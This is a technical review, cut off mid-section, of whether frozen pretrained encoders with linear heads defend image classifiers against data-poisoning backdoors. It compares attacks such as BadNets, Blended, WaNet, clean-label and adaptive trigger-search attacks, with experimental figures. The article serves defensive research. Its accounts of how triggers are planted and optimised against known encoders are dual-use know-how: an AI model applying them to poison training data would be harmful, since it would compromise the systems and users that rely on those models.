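# Frozen pretrained encoders and linear probing as defenses against training-set poisoning

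## How a frozen encoder is meant to keep a backdoor out

In training-set poisoning, an adversary inserts or alters some of the samples a machine-learning model learns from. A common aim is to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model works normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, identified six points at which a backdoor can enter a model. These include data collection, since many large datasets come from volunteers or the open web, and the reuse of a model that somebody else trained.

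Most defenses try to find the poisoned samples or repair the model afterwards. An approach that requires less work is to leave the data as they are and limit which parts of the model they can change. The user takes a network that already turns images into useful features, freezes its weights, and trains only a small final layer on the untrusted labelled data.

### Encoder and head

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The encoder, g, turns an image x into a list of numbers, the features g(x). The head turns the features into one score per class. With a linear head the whole classifier is

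f(x) = W g(x) + b,

where W is a matrix with one row per class, b holds one number per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Linear probing means training W and b while the encoder stays frozen. Fine-tuning the whole network starts from the same pretrained encoder but changes its weights along with the head.

Training a linear head adjusts far fewer weights than training a whole network. ResNet-18, a small network common in this research, has about 11 million weights and produces 512 features, while a linear head on top of it for ten classes has 5,130 weights. The frozen encoder also needs to process each training image only once, because the user can store the features and train the head on them, as *CanViT* (2026) does with encoders from the DINOv3 family. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues designed this family, which comes from Meta, so that one frozen encoder could serve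 many tasks (*DINOv3*, 2025).

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of fine-tuning with that of linear probing, which keeps the encoder frozen, on ten datasets. Fine-tuning averaged 85% and linear probing 83% on test images like the training images, but on images from a different distribution, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. The effect of freezing on accuracy therefore depends on how well the pretrained features suit the task and on whether the images the user cares about resemble the training images.

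Freezing the encoder prevents false labels from changing it. Kumar and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the encoder is a matrix B and the head is a vector v, so the output is v·Bx. The squared error on one sample with label y is (v·Bx − y)², and its gradient with respect to the encoder is 2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ. This gradient depends on y, so every false label influences the encoder during fine-tuning. Linear probing trains only v, so B does not change. A popular compromise trains the head first and then fine-tunes everything, which allows false labels to influence the encoder in the second step.

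### How false labels plant a backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), whose simplest task was recognising handwritten digits. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where normal images are always dark. The attacker then copies some training images, adds the pixel, changes the labels to the target class (a 1 with the pixel might be labelled "5") and puts the copies into the training set. This is a dirty-label attack, so anyone who looked at the poisoned samples would notice the wrong labels.

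The network then trains end to end, so training can change every weight. A 1 with the pixel looks like any other 1 except for the pixel but has a different label, so training can fit both only by making the network respond to the pixel. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images.

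They also found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in the digit classifiers. A set of traffic-sign classifiers misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. In these, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. The defense relies on the fact that linear probing would freeze the part of the network containing these filters and neurons.

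Gu and colleagues let their attacker control both the training process and the data, but an attacker can succeed with much less control. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 samples to a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000, without any knowledge of the model. The trained model then gave the attacker's label to more than 90% of triggered images.

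Four attacks recur throughout the experimental literature:

- **BadNets** stamps a fixed patch on the image, for instance a square of 2 × 2 pixels.
- **Blended**, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, often at 10% strength.
- **WaNet**, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field and adds no pattern.
- **Label-consistent**, from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, puts a patch on distorted images of the target class and keeps their correct labels.

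The first three usually come with false labels. The label-consistent attack uses correct labels, and it needs its distortion to work. Turner and colleagues first tried the patch alone on correctly labelled images. Even when they patched a quarter of the target class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one choice of class. A network can recognise a bird by its shape, so the patch doesn't help it classify the image. They therefore made the images harder to recognise, so that the patch became the easier cue. They did this either with small pixel changes computed to cause errors in another network or by using an image generator to blend the images towards another class.

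Poisoning rates are easy to misread when comparing attacks, because some are percentages of one class and others are percentages of the whole training set. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, has 50,000 training samples split equally among ten classes, so poisoning 25% of one class poisons 2.5% of the training set.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that over 73% of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST digits. Few were tested against clean-label attacks or attackers who knew the defense. A good result against a visible patch on CIFAR-10 is therefore only a minimum requirement for a defense.

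### The defensive argument

The case for freezing the encoder goes back largely to Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data in two ways and plotted where the poisoned images fell in feature space. After ordinary training with labels, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster, under BadNets and under the label-consistent attack alike. After self-supervised learning, which uses no labels and instead trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered views of one image, the poisoned images lay among images of their true class. The complete method that grew out of this, decoupling-based backdoor defense, has further stages, but the core of it is an argument with four premises:

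1. No poisoned label takes part in training the encoder.
2. Without those labels, nothing in the training rewards a trigger detector.
3. A triggered image therefore keeps features close to those of its true class.
4. For a linear head on such features, the poison amounts to ordinary label noise, and the correct labels outweigh it.

A small calculation shows why the last premise is plausible. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, 2,500 images drawn evenly from the nine non-target classes, and relabels them as the target class. About 278 of the 5,000 dogs then carry the target label. If the trigger left no trace in the features, the head could not distinguish those dogs from the other 4,722. At best, it would estimate a 5.6% chance of the target label for any dog, with or without the trigger, so it would still predict "dog".

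Everything changes if the trigger does leave a trace. Write δ for the shift it causes, δ = g(triggered x) − g(x), and write w for a row of W. The trigger then changes the target's score, relative to the true class's score, by

(w_target − w_true) · δ.

A trigger that shifts an image's features by δ changes the prediction to the target class if it raises the target's score relative to the true class's by more than the true class's original lead, provided no third class scores higher. If δ = 0, no head, linear or not, can learn to respond to the trigger. But if δ points in a similar direction for most images, nearly all the training samples that show the shift carry the target label, and training can move the target's row of the weight matrix W towards that direction. Where clean images vary little along that direction, this change barely reduces clean accuracy.

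The head can learn a backdoor from any consistent trace the trigger leaves in the features, even if the encoder has no dedicated trigger detector. A general-purpose encoder may well produce such a trace, because features that are good for many tasks have to register many visual details, including stickers and logos. The step from "no trigger detector" to "features close to the true class" is therefore the least secure in the argument. "Close" is also ambiguous. A dog image with the trigger can have other dogs as its nearest neighbours and still be shifted slightly away from them, and a linear head can exploit that shift if it is always in the same direction. The t-SNE plots of Huang and colleagues cannot rule this out, because t-SNE reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and preserves mainly which points are neighbours.

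Self-supervised training gives a reason to expect small shifts. The encoder trains on views of each image altered by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and Huang and colleagues argue that these changes damage the trigger too much for the encoder to learn it. Their argument is most convincing for a small patch, which a crop can remove entirely. It is less convincing for a Blended overlay, because part of the overlay survives any crop.

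The label-noise premise does not cover label-consistent poison, because its labels are correct. Against that attack, defenders hope the encoder still groups the distorted images with their true class, so that the head can classify them without relying on the patch.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument:

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| No poisoned label reaches the encoder | Holds by construction in linear probing; experiments with backdoored encoders show what follows when the attacker reaches the encoder by another route |
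| No trigger detector forms | Experiments with encoders trained in-house on the poisoned images, without labels |
| Triggered images stay near their true class | Experiments with third-party encoders; attacks designed against a known encoder |
| The poison acts as ordinary label noise | Theory of poisoned linear classifiers; modified ways of training the head; provable guarantees |

### Three cases of trust

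A frozen encoder has to come from somewhere, and the protection depends on its origin.

| Encoder | What the user trusts | What the attacker can touch |
|---|---|---|
| In-house, trained on the untrusted data without labels | The user's own training process | The images that train the encoder; the images and labels that train the head |
| In-house, trained on trusted data | The user's own training process and a separate clean collection | Only the images and labels that train the head |
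| Third-party | The publisher, the publisher's data and the download route | The images and labels that train the head; possibly the encoder itself |

Huang and colleagues worked in the first setting. They allowed the attacker to modify the training set at will but not the network's design or training procedure, and they assumed the user had no clean data. However, removing the labels leaves the attacker's images in the training set, and those images still shape the encoder. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists attacks that exploit this by poisoning unlabelled training images to create encoder backdoors, as well as attacks that alter an encoder's weights directly.

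Training the encoder on trusted data removes that opportunity and gives the defensive argument its fairest test, since the attacker has no influence over the encoder. This requires a large clean dataset and the computing power to train on it. A user who has both may have less need for untrusted data, although labels are often scarcer than images, and the trusted images don't need any.

Using a third-party encoder takes the least computing power, and for users with little of it, this may be the only option. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, distinguish three threats to such users: a poisoned encoder, a poisoned dataset for the user's own task, and both at once from a single attacker who plants the same trigger in each. The encoder could be poisoned by its original provider, by a stranger who adds a backdoor to a clean encoder and uploads the result, or by someone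 who supplied bad pretraining data. Freezing doesn't protect against any of these attackers, because it keeps the weights exactly as they arrived, including any backdoor in them.

Publishing an encoder also helps an attacker who can alter only the dataset. Zhang and colleagues assume this attacker does not know the encoder's design or weights. This assumption favors the defender when the user picks a popular public encoder, because anybody can download it, compute δ for thousands of candidate triggers and keep the one that works best. An encoder trained in-house is private, though an attacker can try to imitate it.

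### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and the baseline

Two measures appear in nearly every experiment. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

attack success rate = Pr[ prediction on triggered x = target | true class of x ≠ target ].

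The attack success rate counts only triggered images whose true class is not the target class. If it included images from the target class, a perfect ten-class model with no backdoor would have a success rate of 10% on a balanced test set, because it would classify those images correctly.

Attackers usually aim for a rate close to 100%, as *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) observes, and against an undefended network they often get it. Defended models produce much lower figures, and these are easy to misread, because a model with no backdoor does not score zero. Every classifier makes mistakes, and some of the mistakes land on the target class by accident. For a model with K equally common classes and clean accuracy a, the baseline is

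(1 − a) / (K − 1).

Linear probing on CIFAR-10 with the self-supervised encoder of Huang and colleagues gave a clean accuracy of about 82%. The other 18% of images are spread over nine wrong classes, an average of 2% per class. An attack success rate of 2% on such a model may therefore reflect ordinary errors and no backdoor. For a network with 95% clean accuracy, ordinary errors would average less than 0.6% per class, so an attack success rate of 2% would be worth investigating.

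That 2% is an average over the ten possible target classes, and the rate for a single class can be well above or below it. Huang and colleagues targeted class 3, which is "cat" in CIFAR-10. Models often confuse cats with dogs, so the baseline for cats is probably higher than 2%.

The formula also assumes that the trigger does not affect a clean model, but some triggers do. In one of the traffic-sign tests of Gu and colleagues, a network trained on clean data classified 90% of ordinary signs correctly but only 82% of signs with a yellow square. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive both cases exactly for a simple two-class model. When the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the success rate at zero poison equals the ordinary error rate, which agrees with the formula for K = 2. When the trigger points towards the target class,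 a strong enough one raises the success rate to 100% without any poisoned samples, and Seddik and Seddik do not call that a backdoor. The proper control is a head trained on the same frozen encoder with clean data and tested with the same trigger. Where an experiment lacks that control, the formula gives a rough substitute.

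## Experiments with an encoder retrained in-house: protection, accuracy and cost

Huang and colleagues tested incomplete versions of their decoupling-based defense to find out what each stage contributes. One of these versions is plain linear probing. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images without labels, froze it, and trained a linear head on all the labels, including the false ones. The attacks and the encoder are several years old, but the experiment separates the effect of the frozen encoder from that of the rest of the method.

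### Linear probing on poisoned CIFAR-10

The encoder learned by SimCLR, a self-supervised method that matches altered views of images. If z_i and z_j are the feature vectors of two views of the same image, the loss for that pair is

−log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the other views in the same batch of images. No label appears in the formula.

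Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and 2.5% (25% of the target class) for the label-consistent attack. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.9 / 100 | 94.1 / 98.3 | 94.8 / 99.2 | 94.3 / 98.6 |
| Full method, but with an encoder trained on the poisoned labels | 93.7 / 100 | 93.5 / 99.9 | 90.7 / 98.5 | 81.9 / 98.4 |
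| Self-supervised encoder, frozen, with a linear head | 82.3 / 5.2 | 81.9 / 12.2 | 82.1 / 5.9 | 80.3 / 9.5 |
| Frozen encoder, head retrained on the less suspicious half of the data | 78.9 / 4.0 | 78.8 / 3.7 | 77.4 / 1.4 | 78.5 / 5.9 |
| Full method | 92.4 / 1.0 | 92.2 / 1.7 | 91.5 / 0.3 | 91.2 / 0.4 |

Linear probing cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 5% and 12%. Ordinary errors account for part of the remainder, since the baseline is about 2% and probably higher for "cat", the target class. The 5.2% for BadNets and the 5.9% for the label-consistent attack could therefore be mostly ordinary errors.

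The 12.2% for Blended is harder to dismiss. When Huang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with a loss meant for noisy labels, the rate fell to 6.2% and clean accuracy stayed at 82%. Only the head's training had changed, so about half of the 12.2% came from what the head had learned from the false labels. The overlay evidently left a trace in the features, as expected of a trigger that survives cropping. It is unclear how much of the other half is a backdoor, because the ablation does not include a head trained on clean labels and tested with the same triggers.

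As a control for freezing itself, Huang and colleagues trained the encoder in the ordinary way, with the poisoned labels, and kept the rest of their method unchanged (second row of the table). The attack success rate stayed above 98% in all four cases. An encoder that has learned from poisoned labels already puts triggered images in a separate cluster, and a new head only has to assign that cluster to the target class, so freezing the encoder preserves the backdoor. The protection comes from training the encoder without the poisoned labels, and freezing matters only because it prevents those labels from changing the encoder afterwards.

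### Why accuracy fell and how the full method recovered it

Linear probing lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points in this experiment. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to two causes. The frozen encoder cannot adapt to the task, and the poisoned samples act as outliers that disturb the training of the head. Their results suggest that the outliers matter little, because accuracy under the label-consistent attack, which uses only correct labels, was 82.1%, practically the same as under BadNets.

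A weak encoder is a more likely cause of the lost accuracy. To save time, Huang and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for their feature plots. They wanted an encoder free of the trigger and did not yet need it to be very accurate. Accuracy drops much less with better frozen features. In *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025) reached 97% to 99% accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 with a linear head on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

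The full method recovers the accuracy by training the encoder again. It ranks the training samples by the loss of the linear head and removes the labels, but not the images, from the half with the highest loss. It then trains the whole network on both halves with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that predicts labels for the unlabelled images, and repeats the ranking after every pass.

The ranking kept nearly all the poison from these four attacks out of the trusted half, which contained only 8 of the 2,500 BadNets samples, 6 of the 2,500 Blended samples, 38 of the 2,500 WaNet samples and 13 of the 1,250 label-consistent samples. A random half would have contained about half of each attack's samples. This is good evidence that poison behaves like label noise on such features, since most of the false labels were evidently hard for the head to fit.

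Removing the suspicious half does not restore accuracy while the encoder stays frozen. When Huang and colleagues retrained only the head on the trusted half, accuracy fell further, to between 77% and 79%. It rose above 91% only when they retrained the whole network. The full method's attack success rates of 0.3% to 1.7% therefore come from a network whose encoder was also trained with labels, and are not results for linear probing.

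### Attacks on the defense itself

Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They assumed an attacker who has the entire clean dataset and knows the network's design. This attacker trains a substitute encoder g by self-supervised learning and then searches for a trigger t that makes

(1/M) Σ_i d( g(x_i with t), c ) − (1/K) Σ_j d( c, c_j )

as small as possible. Here c is the average feature vector of the M triggered images, c_j is the average for class j, K is the number of classes and d is the Euclidean distance. The first term pulls all triggered images together, and the second pushes them away from every class. If the search succeeds, the triggered images form a separate cluster even though no label has touched the encoder, and the head can then learn to give that cluster the target label.

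To make the attack as strong as possible, Huang and colleagues let the trigger cover the whole image and ignored whether a person would notice it. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images against an undefended network and on 1.0% against the full method. They think it failed because the user's encoder starts from different random weights than the attacker's substitute encoder, so a trigger fitted to the substitute does not work on the real one. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the attacker the real encoder, which an attacker would have if the user chose a public one.

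The search also separated the triggered images from all classes without moving them towards the target class. *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, a later paper by Sabolić and colleagues, describes in its supplement a trigger that moves the features of poisoned images towards the average of the target class, again computed on a substitute encoder. With 10% of the whole training set poisoned, this attack succeeded on 99.2% of triggered images after ordinary training but on less than 1% against VIBE, the paper's own defense. VIBE also starts from a self-supervised encoder, but then trains the whole network on labels that it has inferred itself. Both adaptive attacks were therefore tested against complete methods with further safeguards, and neither experiment includes a result for a linear head on a frozen encoder.

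Attacks that were not aimed at any particular encoder did more damage. Sabolić and colleagues ran the full 2022 method again and found several failures:

| Poison | Attack success rate, no defense | Attack success rate, full decoupling method |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend, a stealthier relative of Blended, 1% of CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 99.9% |
| Frequency, an invisible trigger, 10% of CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% |
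| SIG, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 100% |
| CLBA, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 87.6% |

The method also failed when Sabolić and colleagues poisoned the same copy of CIFAR-10 with both the BadNets and label-consistent attacks. The BadNets trigger then worked on 99.7% of images and the label-consistent trigger on 99.8%. Against either attack alone, the method had kept the success rate at 1% or less.

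Against Adap-Blend, the defended network did worse than the undefended one. Huang and colleagues had warned that if poisoned samples get into the trusted half, the last stage of training recreates the backdoor. If that is the explanation, the linear head must have fit Adap-Blend's false labels easily, which it could do only if the frozen features carried a usable trace of the trigger. SIG and CLBA samples can pass the ranking without such a trace, because their labels are correct. Good results against the label-consistent attack therefore do not extend to clean-label attacks in general.

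All these attacks leave the self-supervised training alone, but an attacker can also target that stage by poisoning the unlabelled images. The CTRL attack uses a trigger designed to survive the random alterations of self-supervised training, so that the encoder learns to place triggered images near the target class. In the supplement to *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, a linear head on a SimCLR encoder poisoned in this way had 81.0% clean accuracy and gave the attacker's label to 64.3% of triggered images. Ordinary errors would give that label to about 2%. The attack worked when Sabolić and colleagues stored the poisoned images as 32-bit decimal numbers, but the usual 8-bit format rounded the trigger away.

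### What retraining costs

The self-supervised stage accounts for most of the computing time of in-house linear probing. Huang and colleagues report costs relative to ordinary supervised training: SimCLR took about four times as much computation, training the head about 60% as much and the final stage about twice as much. If these ratios apply to one pass through the data, the total follows from the number of passes:

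| Stage | Passes through CIFAR-10 | Equivalent in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised encoder | 100 | 400 |
| Linear head | 10 | 6 |
| Retraining the whole network | 190 | 380 |
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 200 | 200 |

On that reading, linear probing with an in-house encoder takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and the full method about four times as much. Training the head takes little computation, even though Huang and colleagues apparently ran every image through the encoder again on each pass. Storing the features would reduce it further.

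Sabolić and colleagues measured training times on a single workstation GPU with 20 GB of memory. Self-supervised training of a ResNet-18 took 8.5 hours on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images, and 7.0 hours on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. The remaining stages of the decoupling method added 5.4 and 7.7 hours, respectively. Two rival defenses that skip the self-supervised stage took 2.7 and 3.8 hours in total on CIFAR-100, although one of them took 51.5 hours on the ImageNet subset. Most organisations that train models can manage an overnight run on one GPU, but they have to repeat it for every new dataset, and the time grows with the number of images.

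With a public encoder, this stage is unnecessary, and the main computation is a single pass of the training images through the encoder. Siméoni and colleagues list the number of arithmetic operations per image for each encoder in the DINOv3 family. The time estimates below use these counts and assume 50,000 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels and a GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, a modest rate for current hardware. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear head on ImageNet, measured against the corrected ReaL labels.

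| DINOv3 encoder | Weights | Operations per image | Time for 50,000 images | Linear-probe accuracy, ImageNet-ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 12 billion | 1 minute | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 47 billion | 4 minutes | 89.3% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 163 billion | 14 minutes | 90.2% |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 3,550 billion | 4.9 hours | 90.4% |

Using ViT-B takes four minutes, whereas retraining takes 8.5 hours, more than a hundred times as long. The largest encoder adds about one point of accuracy but loses much of this speed advantage. Siméoni and colleagues measured the accuracies on 512 × 512 images, which take four to five times as many operations, but even at that size the smaller encoders need far less computation than retraining.

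The user also has to run the encoder for every prediction. A ResNet-18 needs about one billion operations for a CIFAR image, so switching to ViT-B makes each prediction take roughly 40 times as much computation. Training the public encoder took a lot of computation too. The 7-billion-weight model needed 61,440 hours on H100 GPUs, or seven years on a single one, and Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 9 million GPU hours. Few users could repeat such a training run to check that the published weights are what the publisher claims.

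### Accuracy on clean data with current encoders

Frozen features now work very well for classifying ordinary photographs. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear heads on ImageNet and obtained 88.4% accuracy with the largest DINOv3 encoder, 87.3% with DINOv2, 89.1% with Google's SigLIP 2 and 89.3% with Meta's Perception Encoder. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a paper on general image and video encoders, also reports 89.3%. The best encoders differ by about a point, so a user who prefers one publisher for safety reasons loses little accuracy on such images.

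Frozen encoders can also match fully fine-tuned systems on harder tasks, but with much larger heads. Siméoni and colleagues put an object detector on a frozen DINOv3 encoder and scored 66.1 on the standard COCO benchmark, against 66.0 for the best fine-tuned rival they list. In segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, they tied with the best fine-tuned system at 63.0. The detector had 100 million trainable weights and the segmentation system had 927 million, whereas linear probing on CIFAR-10 trains a few thousand. A head with 100 million weights that receives detailed features from all over the image is large enough to learn to detect triggers itself, so these results provide little evidence of how accurate a frozen encoder can be while also limiting poisoning.

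VTAB-1k is more informative for comparing linear probing with full fine-tuning on the same encoder. It has 19 small classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. The "natural" tasks use ordinary photographs, the "specialized" ones use medical and satellite images, and the "structured" ones involve predicting properties such as the number of objects or their distance. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reproduces results from 2022 for ViT-B encoders pretrained in three ways. Each cell gives the accuracy of full fine-tuning, then that of linear probing.

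| Pretraining | Natural | Specialized | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.9% / 68.9% | 83.4% / 77.2% | 47.6% / 26.8% |
| MoCo v3, which matches altered views of an image | 72.0% / 67.5% | 84.7% / 81.1% | 52.0% / 30.3% |
| MAE, which fills in hidden parts of an image | 59.3% / 18.9% | 79.7% / 53.7% | 53.8% / 23.7% |

Linear probing scored lower than fine-tuning in every cell. With MoCo v3, the gap was about 4 points on photographs and 22 on structured tasks. An encoder trained to recognise an image after cropping and recolouring is likely to ignore the exact position of objects, and a linear head cannot restore information that the features lack. The MAE encoder did far worse than MoCo v3 when frozen, although the two differed much less after fine-tuning on the specialized and structured tasks. An encoder that is a good starting point for fine-tuning may therefore work poorly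 when frozen. These encoders date from 2021 or earlier. Newer ones would probably score higher, but their results would probably still depend on the task and pretraining method.

A popular way to recover the lost accuracy is to insert adapters, small trainable modules, between the frozen layers. In *AdapterTune* (2026), adapters beat a head trained alone in all 15 combinations of dataset and encoder, by 14.7 points on average. They also beat full fine-tuning in 10 of the 15, which suggests that full fine-tuning can overfit when the training set is small. But adapters undo part of the protection against poisoning, because they learn from the labels and change the features, so a false label can again influence what the network extracts from an image.

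### Data unlike the pretraining images

The largest gap in *AdapterTune* was on SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers. A head trained alone on DeiT-Tiny, a very small encoder, scored 50.8 points below the same encoder with adapters. On pictures of cats and dogs, the gap for that encoder was 0.6 points. Pretraining on photographs of objects teaches an encoder to distinguish breeds of dog, but does less to teach it to distinguish a 3 from an 8. Traffic signs, a common example in the backdoor literature, may pose the same problem because two speed limits can differ by a single digit. A bigger encoder would probably narrow the gap, but the result is still a reason to test the frozen features on the task before relying on them.

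Siméoni and colleagues compared frozen DINOv3 encoders with fine-tuned specialist models on six satellite-image classification tasks. The largest frozen encoder, trained on ordinary web images, averaged 81.6%, while the best fine-tuned specialist averaged 79.9%, but the specialists were much smaller. A frozen DINOv3 encoder of similar size to the specialists, trained on satellite images, averaged 79.6%, about the same as the specialists. Because the frozen and fine-tuned models used different encoders, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of freezing.

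*Now We Know?* (2026) isolates the effect of freezing by testing two Earth-observation encoders both frozen and fine-tuned. The tasks were mostly segmentation, scored from 0 to 1 by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Fine-tuning improved one encoder, TerraMind, by 1 to 8 points out of 100, with the largest gains on linear heads. With a larger head on a flood-mapping dataset, it added only 0.8 points. The other encoder, THOR, usually gained 2 to 5 points, but its score rose from 0.642 to 0.873 in one set of tests with finely divided images. In sea-ice mapping, a linear head on the frozen TerraMind encoder scored 0.092, close to random guessing, so pretraining on satellite data does not guarantee that frozen features suit every satellite task.

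Chest X-rays are the clearest case of a consistent loss. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, used seven collections with 816,183 X-rays in total. They compared the frozen 7-billion-weight DINOv3 encoder, with a small classifier on top, against fully fine-tuned networks of 86 to 89 million weights. Their measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it, so that 50% is chance. These are the results for six of the collections, with images of 512 × 512 pixels:

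| Collection | Frozen DINOv3, 7 billion weights | Best fine-tuned network, under 90 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pedi-CXR (children) | 69.4% | 74.1% |
| VinDr-CXR | 86.8% | 90.5% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| CheXpert | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| UKA-CXR | 85.4% | 88.5% |

The frozen encoder scored 3 to 5 points lower in every comparison, despite having more than 70 times as many weights. DINOv3 learned from natural images, and many findings on an X-ray are faint or small. A hospital that froze the encoder to guard against poisoning would have more missed findings or false alarms in routine use, whether or not anyone attacked the data.

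These comparisons all assume that the training labels are as accurate as those in the original collections, and wrong labels hurt fine-tuned networks too. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues randomly corrupted labels in VinDr-CXR and used them to fine-tune a DINOv3 encoder with 86 million weights. Its AUROC fell from 90.3% to 84.7% with 10% label noise and to 77.9% with 40%. At 10% noise, it scored below the frozen encoder's 86.8% on the original labels. Noise would presumably lower the frozen encoder's score too, but the experiment covered only fine-tuned networks. Most backdoor attacks need to corrupt less than 10% of the training data, and with so little poison the fine-tuned network would probably keep most of its lead in accuracy and remain exposed to the backdoor.

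## Experiments with a third-party encoder and a poisoned training set

Two 2025 studies used poisoned data to train a head on a clean, frozen encoder that had not been trained on those data. Both used this setup as the undefended starting point for their own defenses. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets trigger worked on 5% of images in Sabolić and colleagues' experiment but on 92% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

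### Logistic regression on DINOv2

Sabolić and colleagues used the largest DINOv2 encoder, ViT-G/14, which has about 1.1 billion weights. They froze it and trained a linear head on its features with the cross-entropy loss (logistic regression). They also trained a ResNet-18 end to end under the same attacks, which shows the poison's effect without a frozen encoder.

Their results need a stricter comparison than the baseline formula (1 − a)/(K − 1), which spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes. When a tenth of the training images carry the same false label, the head may favour that label for any image, with or without the trigger. If every mistake on clean images went to the target class, the share of clean images from other classes that received the target label would be

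K(1 − a) / (K − 1).

This is an upper limit on the attack success rate that a general bias towards the target class can explain, so any higher rate must come partly from the trigger. The table gives this limit next to the results for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Share of training set poisoned | Attack success, ResNet-18 trained end to end | Clean accuracy, frozen DINOv2 | Attack success, frozen DINOv2 | Ceiling without a trigger |
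|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10% | 100% | 97.4% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Blended | 10% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| WaNet | 10% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Frequency | 10% | 100% | 97.6% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Adap-Patch | 1% | 80.9% | 99.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Adap-Blend | 1% | 64.9% | 99.0% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Label-consistent | 2.5% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

With the frozen encoder, the attack success rate averaged 6.7%, compared with about 90% for the networks trained end to end. Clean accuracy on this dataset was also higher. Most of the remaining attack success came from Blended (17.8%) and Adap-Blend (15.5%), the two attacks that spread a faint picture over the whole image. Both rates were far above their ceilings, and Adap-Blend needed only 500 poisoned images. The small-patch attacks succeeded much less often, and the Frequency result could be due almost entirely to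 a general bias towards the target class.

When Sabolić and colleagues trained their own defense on the same frozen encoder, all seven attack success rates stayed below 1%, so the triggers were not pushing images towards the target class without poisoning. The logistic regression had therefore learned from the false labels to respond to the overlays. A faint overlay evidently changes DINOv2's features consistently enough for a linear head to use it.

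The 0.2% for the label-consistent attack is probably due to the strength of the encoder. According to their supplement, Sabolić and colleagues distorted the poisoned images by changing each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, which may not have been enough to confuse DINOv2. They did not test logistic regression on DINOv2 against SIG and CLBA, the clean-label attacks that had defeated the full decoupling method, so this one good result is weak evidence that the defense works against clean-label attacks in general.

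An attack success rate of 18% is a large improvement on 98%, but its practical value depends on how often the attacker can try. Someone who wants to get a particular kind of image past a filter can add the trigger to several images and keep one that works, which doesn't take long if about one in six does. The defense would protect much better against an attacker who gets a single attempt with an image chosen by somebody else.

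### Heads that learn from no poisoned labels

A user could avoid the false labels by building the head without labels, and Sabolić and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first was zero-shot classification with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. This method needs no training set for the task. The user writes a short description of each class, a text encoder turns each description into a vector, and the classifier picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's features. The second was k-means, which sorts the images into groups with similar features.

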